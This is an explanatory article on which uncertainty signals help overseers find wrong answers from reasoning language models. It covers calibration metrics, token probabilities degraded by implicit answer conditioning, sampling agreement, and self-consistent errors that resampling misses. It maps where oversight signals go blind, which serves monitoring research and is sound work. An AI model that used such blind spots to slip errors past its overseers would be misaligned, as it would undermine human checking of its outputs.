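# Which uncertainty signals remain meaningful for oversight of models that reason before answering

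## What an uncertainty signal is and how it is judged

An overseer is the person, team or automated system that decides whether to accept, check or reject a language model's output. It often receives more answers than it can check. Suppose a team gets a thousand answers a day, a hundred of them wrong, and has time to check fifty. If it picks the fifty at random, it will find about five errors. An uncertainty signal is a number for each answer that tends to be different for wrong answers than for right ones, so the team should find more errors by using it to choose which answers to check.

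The most familiar signal is a by-product of how a language model writes. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can run to hundreds of thousands of entries, and a sampling procedure picks one. The token probability is the probability the model assigned to the token that came out, given all the text before it. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$, the token probabilities multiply:

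$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

An answer's sequence probability is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a sequence probability of 0.72. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use perplexity instead, which averages over the tokens (1.18 here, where 1 would mean complete certainty). Another variant, mean token entropy, measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary at each step.

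Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of working, the reasoning trace, before its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for this feature of the company's Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Because the answer $y$ comes after the trace $r$, its token probabilities depend on $r$ as well as on the question $x$, and the probability an overseer could read off is $P(y \mid x, r)$.

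Users usually cannot read the trace. The large commercial providers now hide the reasoning, which means they show users only a summary or nothing at all. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens but reports their number and supplies a summary on request. Anthropic never returns the raw trace either. A different model writes the summary, and with newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 the user has to request it. Google offers summaries of the raw thoughts of its Gemini models. Anyone studying the wording of a trace therefore needs a model that exposes it, or must work from a paraphrase.

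A system may also use multi-pass inference, in which it samples many attempts at a question and then selects one or merges them. OpenAI's pro mode, which performs more model work per answer than its standard mode, may work this way. When a system merges runs, the token probabilities of any single run describe that run, not the merged answer the overseer sees.

### Four signals and the access they need

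Researchers can use token probability only if the provider releases the probabilities. Sampling agreement is the share of independent samples for the same question that give the most common answer. It requires only output text, but from many runs. Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the model's output that expresses how likely its answer is to be right, and it requires output text from only one run. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) to predict whether an answer is correct. It requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Researchers also use features of the reasoning text, such as its length or hedging words, when they have access to that text.

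These requirements rule out many signals in practice. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove log probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) from any request that uses reasoning. Two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, have no setting that turns reasoning off, so their customers cannot use token probability as an uncertainty signal.

Sampling agreement is simple to write down. With $K$ samples, answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and most common answer $\hat{a}$, it is

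$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat{a}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, point out that each sample from a reasoning model is a complete run, trace and answer together, which makes the signal expensive. Some researchers replace the share with the entropy of the answers, as Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, do. The two can differ. Ten samples that split five and five between two answers have an agreement of 0.5, and so do ten samples in which five agree and the other five all differ, but the entropy is about twice as high in the second case.

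The names of these signals can mislead. Papers usually call stated confidence "verbalized confidence" and sampling agreement "self-consistency". In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) use "self-reported confidence" for a different signal. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of the token "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An overseer who has only text cannot compute this signal because it requires token probabilities, even though the method resembles asking the model for its opinion.

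### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be good in two ways, and being good in one does not guarantee the other.

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: of the answers that get 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by their confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

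$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A score of zero is best. The number of bins is a convention. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) use ten bins of equal width in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, while *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reasoning traces, uses twenty.

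Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so halving them all leaves AUROC unchanged. Del and colleagues chose it for that reason, since stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

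The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also measures ranking, but it is closer to the overseer's job. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it to summarise how much rejecting the most uncertain responses improves the quality of the remaining set. Welch and colleagues use a version in which they discard answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the error rate of those that remain. Discarding in random order leaves the error rate flat on average, while a perfect ranking discards every error before any correct answer. PRR is the area between the signal's curve and the random line, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random line. It is 0 for a random ranking, 1 for a perfect one and negative for one worse than random.

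The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. *ChainUQ* (2026), which proposes an uncertainty measure based on the consistency of reasoning, describes the Brier score as capturing both calibration and sharpness. A little algebra shows how. Group the answers by the confidence $c$ they received, and let $w_c$ be the share of answers in a group and $a_c$ the fraction of them that are right. Then

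$$\text{Brier}=\sum_c w_c\,(c-a_c)^2+\sum_c w_c\,a_c(1-a_c)$$

The left-hand sum penalizes scores that don't match how often the answers are right, and the right-hand sum penalizes giving right and wrong answers the same score.

### A hundred answers, two signals

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 70 are right. Signal A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Signal B gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.90 to each wrong one.

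| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.277 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| PRR | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.243 |
| Errors the signal implies (true number: 30) | 30 | 3.7 |
| Errors found by checking the 30 least confident answers | about 9 | 30 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers with confidence 0.70 are right. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, all of which comes from mixing right and wrong answers at the same confidence.

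Signal B has the opposite profile. Every right answer outranks every wrong one. But the 30 wrong answers carry a confidence of 0.90 when none of them is right, which contributes 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27 to the ECE, and the right answers add 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. The Brier score of about 0.243 is entirely a penalty for scale. (The ECE assumes that each value has its own bin. With ten bins, 0.90 may fall into the same bin as 0.99, and the ECE drops to 0.263 although nothing about the signal has changed.)

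Which signal is better depends on what the overseer wants to know. A is better for estimating how many of the 100 answers are wrong, perhaps to decide whether the whole batch is fit to use, because it gives exactly the right figure while B is off by a factor of eight. Only B helps the overseer choose which answers to check. Thirty checks guided by B find all the errors, while thirty guided by A find about nine, the same as checking at random. A has a slightly better Brier score, so an overseer who chose signals by Brier score alone would pick A even when they needed to know which answers to check.

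An overseer who has marked a sample of past answers can repair B by reading 0.99 as "right" and 0.90 as "wrong", which makes every measure in the table perfect, but no relabelling can make A rank answers. A's calibration is also fragile. If the next batch is harder and only 40% of the answers are right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. A is in effect the average accuracy of an earlier batch, which the overseer could have learned by checking some answers at random.

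Real signals can also rank well but be poorly calibrated, though the gap is less extreme. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compares signals on models that answer questions about medical images. A signal computed from the probability of the answer label was among the best at ranking on 11 of 12 models, but among the worst calibrated on several of them. With GPT-4.1-Mini, ranking was competitive, but every method had an ECE above 39 percentage points.

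Two signals can also be about equally well calibrated but differ widely in ranking. Nan and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small non-reasoning model, on grade-school math problems. Perplexity and sampling agreement had almost the same ECE, 0.056 and 0.054, but the AUROC was 0.694 for perplexity and 0.891 for agreement. The Brier score for agreement was about half that for perplexity.

As in the example, rescaling improves calibration but not ranking. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities, to token entropy on 790 questions. The ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.021, but the Brier score only fell from 0.285 to 0.247, and a signal that gave every answer 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The raw signal's AUROC was 0.599, and rescaling could not improve it because it does not reorder the answers. Good ranking is therefore harder to achieve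 than good calibration, which is why Welch and colleagues treat ECE as secondary for deciding which answers to withhold.

### What "confidence" can mean

All of these measures compare a signal with whether the answer was right, but some of the signals measure something else, which is easy to miss because they are all called "confidence".

Confidence can mean the chance that the answer is right, which is what the overseer wants to know. *Probability is Not Enough* defines it for reasoning models as the probability of correctness given the question, the trace and the answer, and distinguishes it from uncertainty over the possible answers before the model has followed any particular trace. For example, samples for a question might split 60 to 40 between two answers, but one trace may contain a sound derivation and another an obvious mistake, so their answers should not get the same confidence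 score.

Confidence can also mean how firmly the model is committed to its answer. Token probability measures this, but Welch and colleagues argue that after the model has reasoned, it reflects commitment to the reasoning trace more than uncertainty about correctness. Sampling agreement measures commitment across runs. A model that answers 12 on half its runs and 15 on the other half may assign nearly full probability to each answer as it writes it. Hobelsberger and colleagues warn that a model can also repeat the same wrong answer on every run, so even complete agreement can be useless as a sign of correctness.

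Another signal is how sure the model sounds. A stated confidence of 95% is on its face an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, but it is also text the model wrote, and training shapes how a model writes. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that stated confidence was systematically too high and linked this to developers training models to sound assured. On grade-school mathematics problems, their test model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, stated an average confidence of 98.8% but got only 65.1% of the answers right. Its stated confidence was also barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.548.

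Early work gave some reason to expect more from a model's view of its own answers. According to Welch and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can estimate the probability that a given answer is correct when asked directly. This shows that the models of the time contained information about correctness. But the finding predates reasoning models, and it leaves open which signals still carry that information when a model produces a long reasoning trace before answering.

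## Why token probabilities stop measuring confidence after a model has reasoned

A language model that answers straight away has a single probability distribution over answers, and the token probability is a direct reading of it. A reasoning model samples a trace first and then answers with that trace in its context. It could have written many other traces for the same question, so the probability that it gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is a sum over all of them:

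$$P(a \mid x)=\sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Here $P(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes trace $r$, and $P(a \mid x, r)$ is the probability that it then answers $a$. An overseer who looks at the answer tokens' probabilities sees only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for the one trace the model sampled.

Suppose that 60% of the traces a model might write for some question conclude A and the other 40% conclude B. After either kind of trace, the model gives the trace's conclusion with probability 0.99 and the other answer with probability 0.01. Then

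$$P(A \mid x)=0.6\times 0.99+0.4\times 0.01=0.598$$

On a contested question, a model might conclude A in some reasoning traces and B in others, with a token probability of 0.99 for the final answer each time. If the probability is also 0.99 on an easy question where every trace concludes A, the overseer can't use it to tell the two questions apart.

Averaging over more runs does not fix this if each run is scored on its own answer, because every run contributes about 0.99. The same point holds for entropy. The entropy of the model's answers $A$ splits into two parts, where $R$ is the trace:

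$$H(A)=H(A \mid R)+I(A;R)$$

In the example, $H(A)$ is 0.67 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), close to the 0.69 of an even split between two answers. Once the trace is written, the remaining uncertainty, $H(A \mid R)$, is only 0.06. The other 0.62 is the mutual information between trace and answer, which is the uncertainty resolved as the model writes the trace. Measures computed from answer tokens miss all of it, so estimating it requires comparing answers across traces.

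The 0.598 isn't the probability that A is correct either. The identity shows that the token probability loses information about what the model might have answered, but it doesn't show how much this matters for finding errors. If wrong answers tended to follow traces that ended without a clear conclusion, the surviving factor could still rank correct answers above wrong ones.

### The fall in ranking quality

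In March 2026, Welch and colleagues measured how much reasoning degrades token probabilities as a measure of confidence in vision-language models, which take an image and a text question. They ran four open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with and without an instruction to think step by step. They also compared the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B with a version its developers had trained to reason. The benchmarks were OK-VQA (questions about images that need outside knowledge), MathVista (visual mathematics), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level exam questions) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (identifying cat and dog breeds). Oxford-IIIT Pet served as a control because reasoning should help little with that task.

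They computed four token measures on the answer tokens, leaving out the trace: sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy and Monte Carlo sequence entropy. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log probability of the answer over ten sampled runs, so after reasoning it estimates the 0.06 in the example above, not the 0.67.

For mean token entropy on Qwen3-VL-8B, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one) changed as follows, with accuracy in brackets:

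| Benchmark | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.735 (79.3%) | 0.205 (76.2%) | 0.086 (77.2%) |
| OK-VQA | 0.510 (55.9%) | 0.174 (52.1%) | 0.065 (56.0%) |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.479 (38.1%) | 0.376 (46.0%) | 0.403 (56.6%) |
| MathVista | 0.413 (63.6%) | 0.171 (70.4%) | −0.056 (80.3%) |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained version's accuracy was almost 17 percentage points higher, but ranking its answers by token probability became slightly worse than random at separating right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who switched to this version would face fewer errors but could no longer use token probabilities to find them.

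Any uncertainty signal would look worse if reasoning corrected the errors that are easy to spot and left the hard ones. That cannot be the main reason token probabilities got worse on OK-VQA, where accuracy fell or stayed level. It also explains the MathVista results poorly, because sampling agreement ranked the answers much better after reasoning than before. On the pet benchmark, agreement got worse too, so some of the decline there may not be specific to token probabilities.

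Results for the other models moved in the same direction by varying amounts. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.747 to 0.153 with no gain in accuracy. On OK-VQA, the same model's PRR fell from 0.682 to 0.539, which is still a useful signal. Calibration usually worsened too, with the expected calibration error of sequence probability rising in 13 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs.

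One exception is MMMU-Pro-Vision, where Monte Carlo sequence entropy ranked the reasoning-trained model's answers better than the ordinary model's (PRR 0.556 against 0.447). The single-run measures also declined least on this benchmark. This may be because more traces end without a clear conclusion on very hard questions, and the answer token's probability would still reflect this, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

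The choice of metric can hide the problem. Welch and colleagues also report how often an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds. For mean token entropy on MathVista, this measure improved from 0.146 to 0.108, but only because the reasoning-trained model made fewer errors.

### Implicit answer conditioning

Their explanation is implicit answer conditioning. A token's probability measures how likely it is to come next in the text, so the answer tokens become more probable when the trace already contains or implies the answer. In one of their examples, the model reasons that a length is 3 inches when the true length is 2. Because the trace already contains that conclusion, the model assigns "3" a higher probability than when it gave the same wrong answer without reasoning.

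Several observations fit this account. The probability of the eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate during a trace whether that answer was right or wrong. It was also higher in traces that mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers alone. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length alone does not explain the rise.

Reasoning makes token probability worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones only if it raises some answers' scores more than others for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how often the trace repeats its conclusion. Scores crowded just below 1 then differ mostly because of that variation. Raising every score by the same amount would leave the order unchanged.

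The best evidence is an intervention. Welch and colleagues took traces from Qwen3-VL-8B that contained the predicted answer, replaced every exact mention of it with a mask symbol, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. Accuracy could not change, because the answers were fixed. As a control they masked an equal number of random tokens. The PRR of sequence probability was:

| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
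|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer mentions masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On the 3,900 OK-VQA questions, hiding the answer recovered about 94% of the lost ranking quality. This strongly supports the mechanism, but the no-reasoning row is based on a different set of answers, so it is only a rough upper bound.

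On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and random masking made things worse. A mathematical trace can imply its answer without stating it. For example, "3 × 4 =" still reveals the answer when "12" is hidden. Masking may also break the working that the model needs to assess the answer. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, so the case for implicit answer conditioning is weaker in mathematics than in short factual questions.

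### Text-only models

The effect also appears without images, which add a complication because a reasoning trace can reach a firm conclusion about a picture that remains ambiguous. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven language models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. All seven gave their chosen option a higher probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong.

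Reasoning also changes which answers a model gives, which makes calibration harder to compare. Over all questions, calibration error rose with reasoning for five models and fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so its accuracy was identical in both cases. On these questions, calibration error rose for all seven models. It went from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

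One of their cases shows that an answer's probability can rise after reasoning even when the reasoning contradicts the answer. A question asks which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its trace, the model wrongly lists bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom, but it then picks bradycardia as the answer, which happens to be correct. The probability of that answer was about 10 percentage points higher than when the model answered directly.

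In another case, the model followed coherent but mistaken reasoning to a wrong option and gave it a probability of 94%, whereas sound reasoning typically led to more than 99%. The probabilities therefore still carry some information, but in differences of only a few percentage points near 100%. These were older models prompted to reason, and the small rise for GPT-4o suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

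### How early a model settles on its answer

If the answer tokens only repeat a conclusion, the model must have reached it earlier. Researchers test this by cutting off a reasoning trace partway, adding the marker that ends the reasoning, and making the model answer immediately. Repeating this at different points in the trace gives a sequence of trial answers.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) compared trial answers from partway through the reasoning with the final answer, for five reasoning models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. These figures somewhat overstate how much of the reasoning is redundant, because a model could still move away from that answer and return to it.

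Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the stricter criterion of the last change of answer and still found that about half the tokens came afterwards. On harder benchmarks the share was 32% to 67%. How often the answer changed depended heavily on the type of task. When models had to choose a software tool, their answer before any reasoning never changed in 87% to 99% of cases. On problems with numeric answers, it changed at least once in 69% to 92% of cases. Reasoning therefore does affect answers in mathematics, but much of the trace still comes after the last change.

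In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) followed the probability of the correct answer through individual reasoning traces and found that it often jumped at one point instead of climbing steadily. Passages after the jump that begin with "wait" tend to re-check an answer the model has already reached. Each re-check may mention the answer again, which raises its token probability further.

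The probability is also unreliable when read earlier, before this repetition. Min and colleagues found the first point in each trace where a trial answer's probability exceeded 0.95. If the signal were calibrated, at most 5% of those answers would be wrong. On average, 44% were wrong, and in 42% of those cases the model went on to reach the right answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the strongest of the five models, 38.5% of these high-probability trial answers were wrong, about twice the error rate of its final answers.

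### When a higher probability goes with error

A signal that has only become weak is still safe to combine with others, but one that changes direction is not. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026), Althoubi reported such a change in Qwen3-8B, which can reason or answer directly with the same weights. Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six signals to predict correctness, and the coefficient on the answer's log probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on.

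At 32 billion parameters, the weight was negative in both modes, −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on, so there was no reversal. Across the study, the weight was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four that did not reason.

Each of these weights describes what log probability adds to the other five signals, which include agreement and trace length, so a negative weight does not mean that log probability alone would rank answers backwards. In the direct evidence, from the reasoning-trained model on MathVista, log probability alone gave rankings that were close to random, a few of them slightly negative.

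The direction of the signal varies by benchmark, so an overseer cannot correct it by always flipping the sign. Althoubi found that the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks for a single model. Anyone using the signal would have to check its direction on answers graded for correctness, from the same model and the same kind of task.

Althoubi also cites a result from real data that is close to the 60/40 example. Bahuguna (2026) examined runs that disagreed with the majority answer on hard science questions. The median margin for these runs' answers was 20.52 nats, a factor of roughly 800 million, and the runs were as firmly committed as those that agreed with the majority.

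### Scoring the whole trace

The answer tokens are a tiny part of the output, so an obvious fix is to use the probabilities of the reasoning trace as well. Multiplying them all together doesn't work, because a trace of 1,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and a correct trace can be as improbable as a wrong one. Researchers have instead tried to summarise the probabilities or select the ones that matter.

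DeepConf, the method of *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), looks for the weakest stretch of a trace. At each position $t$ it takes the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_t^{(1)}, \dots, p_t^{(k)}$, and computes

$$c_t=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

$c_t$ is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the other tokens then have very small probabilities with large negative logarithms. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest average. A system can drop low-scoring traces before taking a majority vote, or stop them while the model is still writing. *Deep Think with Confidence* reports up to 84.7% fewer generated tokens than ordinary majority voting, with equal or better accuracy.

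DeepConf's score can save tokens in a vote, but that doesn't show it can tell an overseer which answers are wrong. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested whether the score separates right traces from wrong ones, using 8,000 traces from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Traces were compared only with others for the same problem, to remove differences in difficulty. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score had an AUROC of 0.585, where 0.5 is chance, while ranking traces from shortest to longest gave 0.715. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the figures were 0.625 and 0.636. After controlling for length, the score's AUROC fell close to chance on both sets, to 0.486 on MATH500 and 0.520 on GSM8K.

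Part of the reason is that the measure is a minimum. A longer trace gives the 2,048-token average of confidence more chances to dip, so its lowest value tends to be lower even if nothing has gone wrong. Averaging would suppress this effect if confidence fluctuated independently from token to token, but it drifts slowly. Mallappa checked this within single MATH500 traces. As the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the minimum fell by 0.74, compared with only 0.15 when the same values were shuffled into random order.

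This result comes from one small model on two fairly easy benchmarks, and only 31 of the 200 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong traces to compare. Larger models on harder problems might behave differently. Still, the result suggests another explanation for the token savings, which is that almost any traces can be discarded without harm once a vote has stabilised. In Mallappa's simulations, stopping traces according to their confidence did no better than sampling fewer of them. Althoubi tested weighting votes by confidence in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote.

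Attention-chain methods instead select tokens by following the model's attention weights (which determine how much each earlier token influences a later one) back through the trace from the answer, then multiply the selected tokens' probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* tested whether those probabilities matter by keeping the selected tokens but replacing each probability with a constant shared by all of a model's traces on a dataset. This generally improved calibration.

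If a constant $c$ replaces the probability of each of the $S$ selected tokens, the score is $c^S$, which depends only on how many tokens the method selects. The probabilities apparently contributed nothing useful to calibration. Replacing them with each trace's average probability, a less drastic change, lowered the mean calibration error across eight models and four benchmarks from 30.8% to 23.6%. These tests measured only calibration, so they do not show whether the selected probabilities help with ranking.

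### What the providers return

Most of these measurements are impossible on the leading commercial models. OpenAI's bar on log probabilities in requests that use reasoning is not new. In July 2025 documentation, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reproduces an error message to the same effect. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer reference page, warns more generally that parameter support can differ for newer reasoning models.

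OpenAI says some of its models accept a reasoning setting of "none". This setting may make log probabilities available again, but they would apply to an answer the model gave without reasoning first. That answer may differ from the reasoned one and is often worse.

According to a forum reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Google's Gemini models do not yet support log probabilities through their OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply does not cover Gemini's own interface. Masking and whole-trace scoring need the original tokens, so they cannot use the summaries that Google and Anthropic supply. OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens gives the length of a trace but not its token probabilities.

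An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can see the full trace and every token probability, so nearly all the evidence in this area comes from open-weight models, most of them small.

### Answers selected or merged from several runs

Multi-pass inference further separates the token probability from the answer the overseer sees. Suppose a system samples nine runs on the 60/40 question and returns the majority answer. The token probability is 0.99 in every run, whether or not that run's answer wins. The chance that the system returns A is about 73% with nine runs and about 98% with 101. Neither figure is the probability that A is right, and the second is higher only because a larger vote more reliably finds the model's most common answer.

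If a system samples several runs and returns the one with the highest token probability, that probability will tend to be too high because it is the maximum of several noisy estimates. If a separate checker picks the run instead, the run's token probability doesn't reflect what the checker found.

Merging is the most extreme case. The model reads $K$ drafts $d_1, \dots, d_K$, perhaps does more reasoning $r$, and writes a new answer $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x, d_1, \dots, d_K, r)$. The drafts usually state candidate answers. In a small experiment with a similar structure, Welch and colleagues had a model repeatedly reason about and answer each of 200 MathVista questions while its earlier attempts stayed in the conversation. After a single round, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1, with no matching gain in accuracy.

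## Agreement between repeated samples

When a model answers the same question several times, differences between the answers reveal uncertainty that the model resolves while writing each trace. To measure agreement, an overseer runs the model $k$ times with random sampling, so that each run produces its own trace. The overseer then takes only the final answers and groups those that mean the same thing, such as "0.5" and "1/2". The signal is the share of runs in the largest group, or the entropy of the shares of all the groups.

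Each run samples a new reasoning trace, so the share of runs that give answer $a$ estimates $P(a \mid x)$, the probability of that answer across all possible traces, whereas a single token probability reflects only one trace. On the 60/40 question from the previous section, ten runs will return about six As and four Bs. The standard error with ten runs is about 0.15, and it shrinks with more runs.

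When a model answers without reasoning, the token probability already equals $P(a \mid x)$, the probability of answer $a$ given question $x$, and ten samples give only a noisy estimate of it. Agreement between samples should therefore be a weaker signal than token probability for a model that answers directly, but a stronger one for a model that reasons.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method for getting better answers by sampling several chains of reasoning and returning the most common answer. Using the vote share as a confidence score came later, as Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

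Extracting the answers takes some care. In Althoubi's data, one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a four-option test until Althoubi removed the responses that named none of the options.

For free-form answers, exact matching is too strict. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. An auxiliary model judges whether one text follows from another, and two answers go into the same cluster if each follows from the other. In its simplest form, with $p_j$ the share of samples in cluster $j$, the measure is

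$$SE=-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples mean the same thing. The result depends on the auxiliary model that groups the samples by meaning, which can split one answer into two clusters or merge two different answers into one.

### Agreement before and after reasoning

Welch and colleagues also measured agreement across ten samples in the experiments where token probabilities became a worse signal of uncertainty. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B when it answers directly and for the version trained to reason.

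| Benchmark | Sequence probability, direct | Agreement, direct | Sequence probability, reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.345 | 0.011 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.107 | 0.357 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.436 | 0.110 | 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.525 | 0.120 | 0.223 |

In every row, agreement is the weaker signal when the model answers directly and the stronger one when it reasons, as the sum over traces predicts. On MathVista, agreement is good enough to find most of the errors early.

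Pet classification is the exception to the general improvement. Agreement still beats sequence probability there, but at 0.223 it is less than half as good as it was without reasoning. This is unlikely to be specific to one model, because when Welch and colleagues prompted four models to reason step by step, agreement got worse on the pet benchmark and better on the other three benchmarks for every model. One possible reason is that naming a breed depends on a single perception. If the model misreads the picture in the same way each time, every trace will lead to the same wrong breed.

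Prompting models to reason also lowered the calibration error of agreement between samples in all 16 pairings of model and benchmark, and agreement became the best calibrated of three signals in 13 of them.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement can't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They compared a model's most likely answer to a question with 15 randomly sampled answers, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 were wrong and meant the same thing.

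On science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.88. On self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The definition nearly guarantees this result, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of about zero, and no right answer can have a lower one. Other signals also got worse, which the definition does not guarantee. For example, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63.

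Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that continues, resampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Ding's study shows how large that share can be on hard questions. Its 53 participants, all from a graduate course, drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. The questions came from competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive but weak in every condition, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

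GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement of the models on GPQA, averaging 0.89, but was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Its agreement was at least 0.8 on 77% of entries, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The course did not record which versions of the models it used, but Ding reran the test on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found higher agreement at equal accuracy.

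Repeated samples agree partly because the options stay in the same order. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content under every ordering on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. An overseer who samples a multiple-choice question repeatedly should shuffle the options between runs, so that a model's preference for a particular letter shows up as disagreement.

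These are older models that do not reason before answering. In a smaller test, Ding sampled three Claude models that do reason internally, ten times per question. On questions where a model's agreement was at least 0.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time. Some of those answers may have been wrongly marked as errors, since Ding found questions in the set that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

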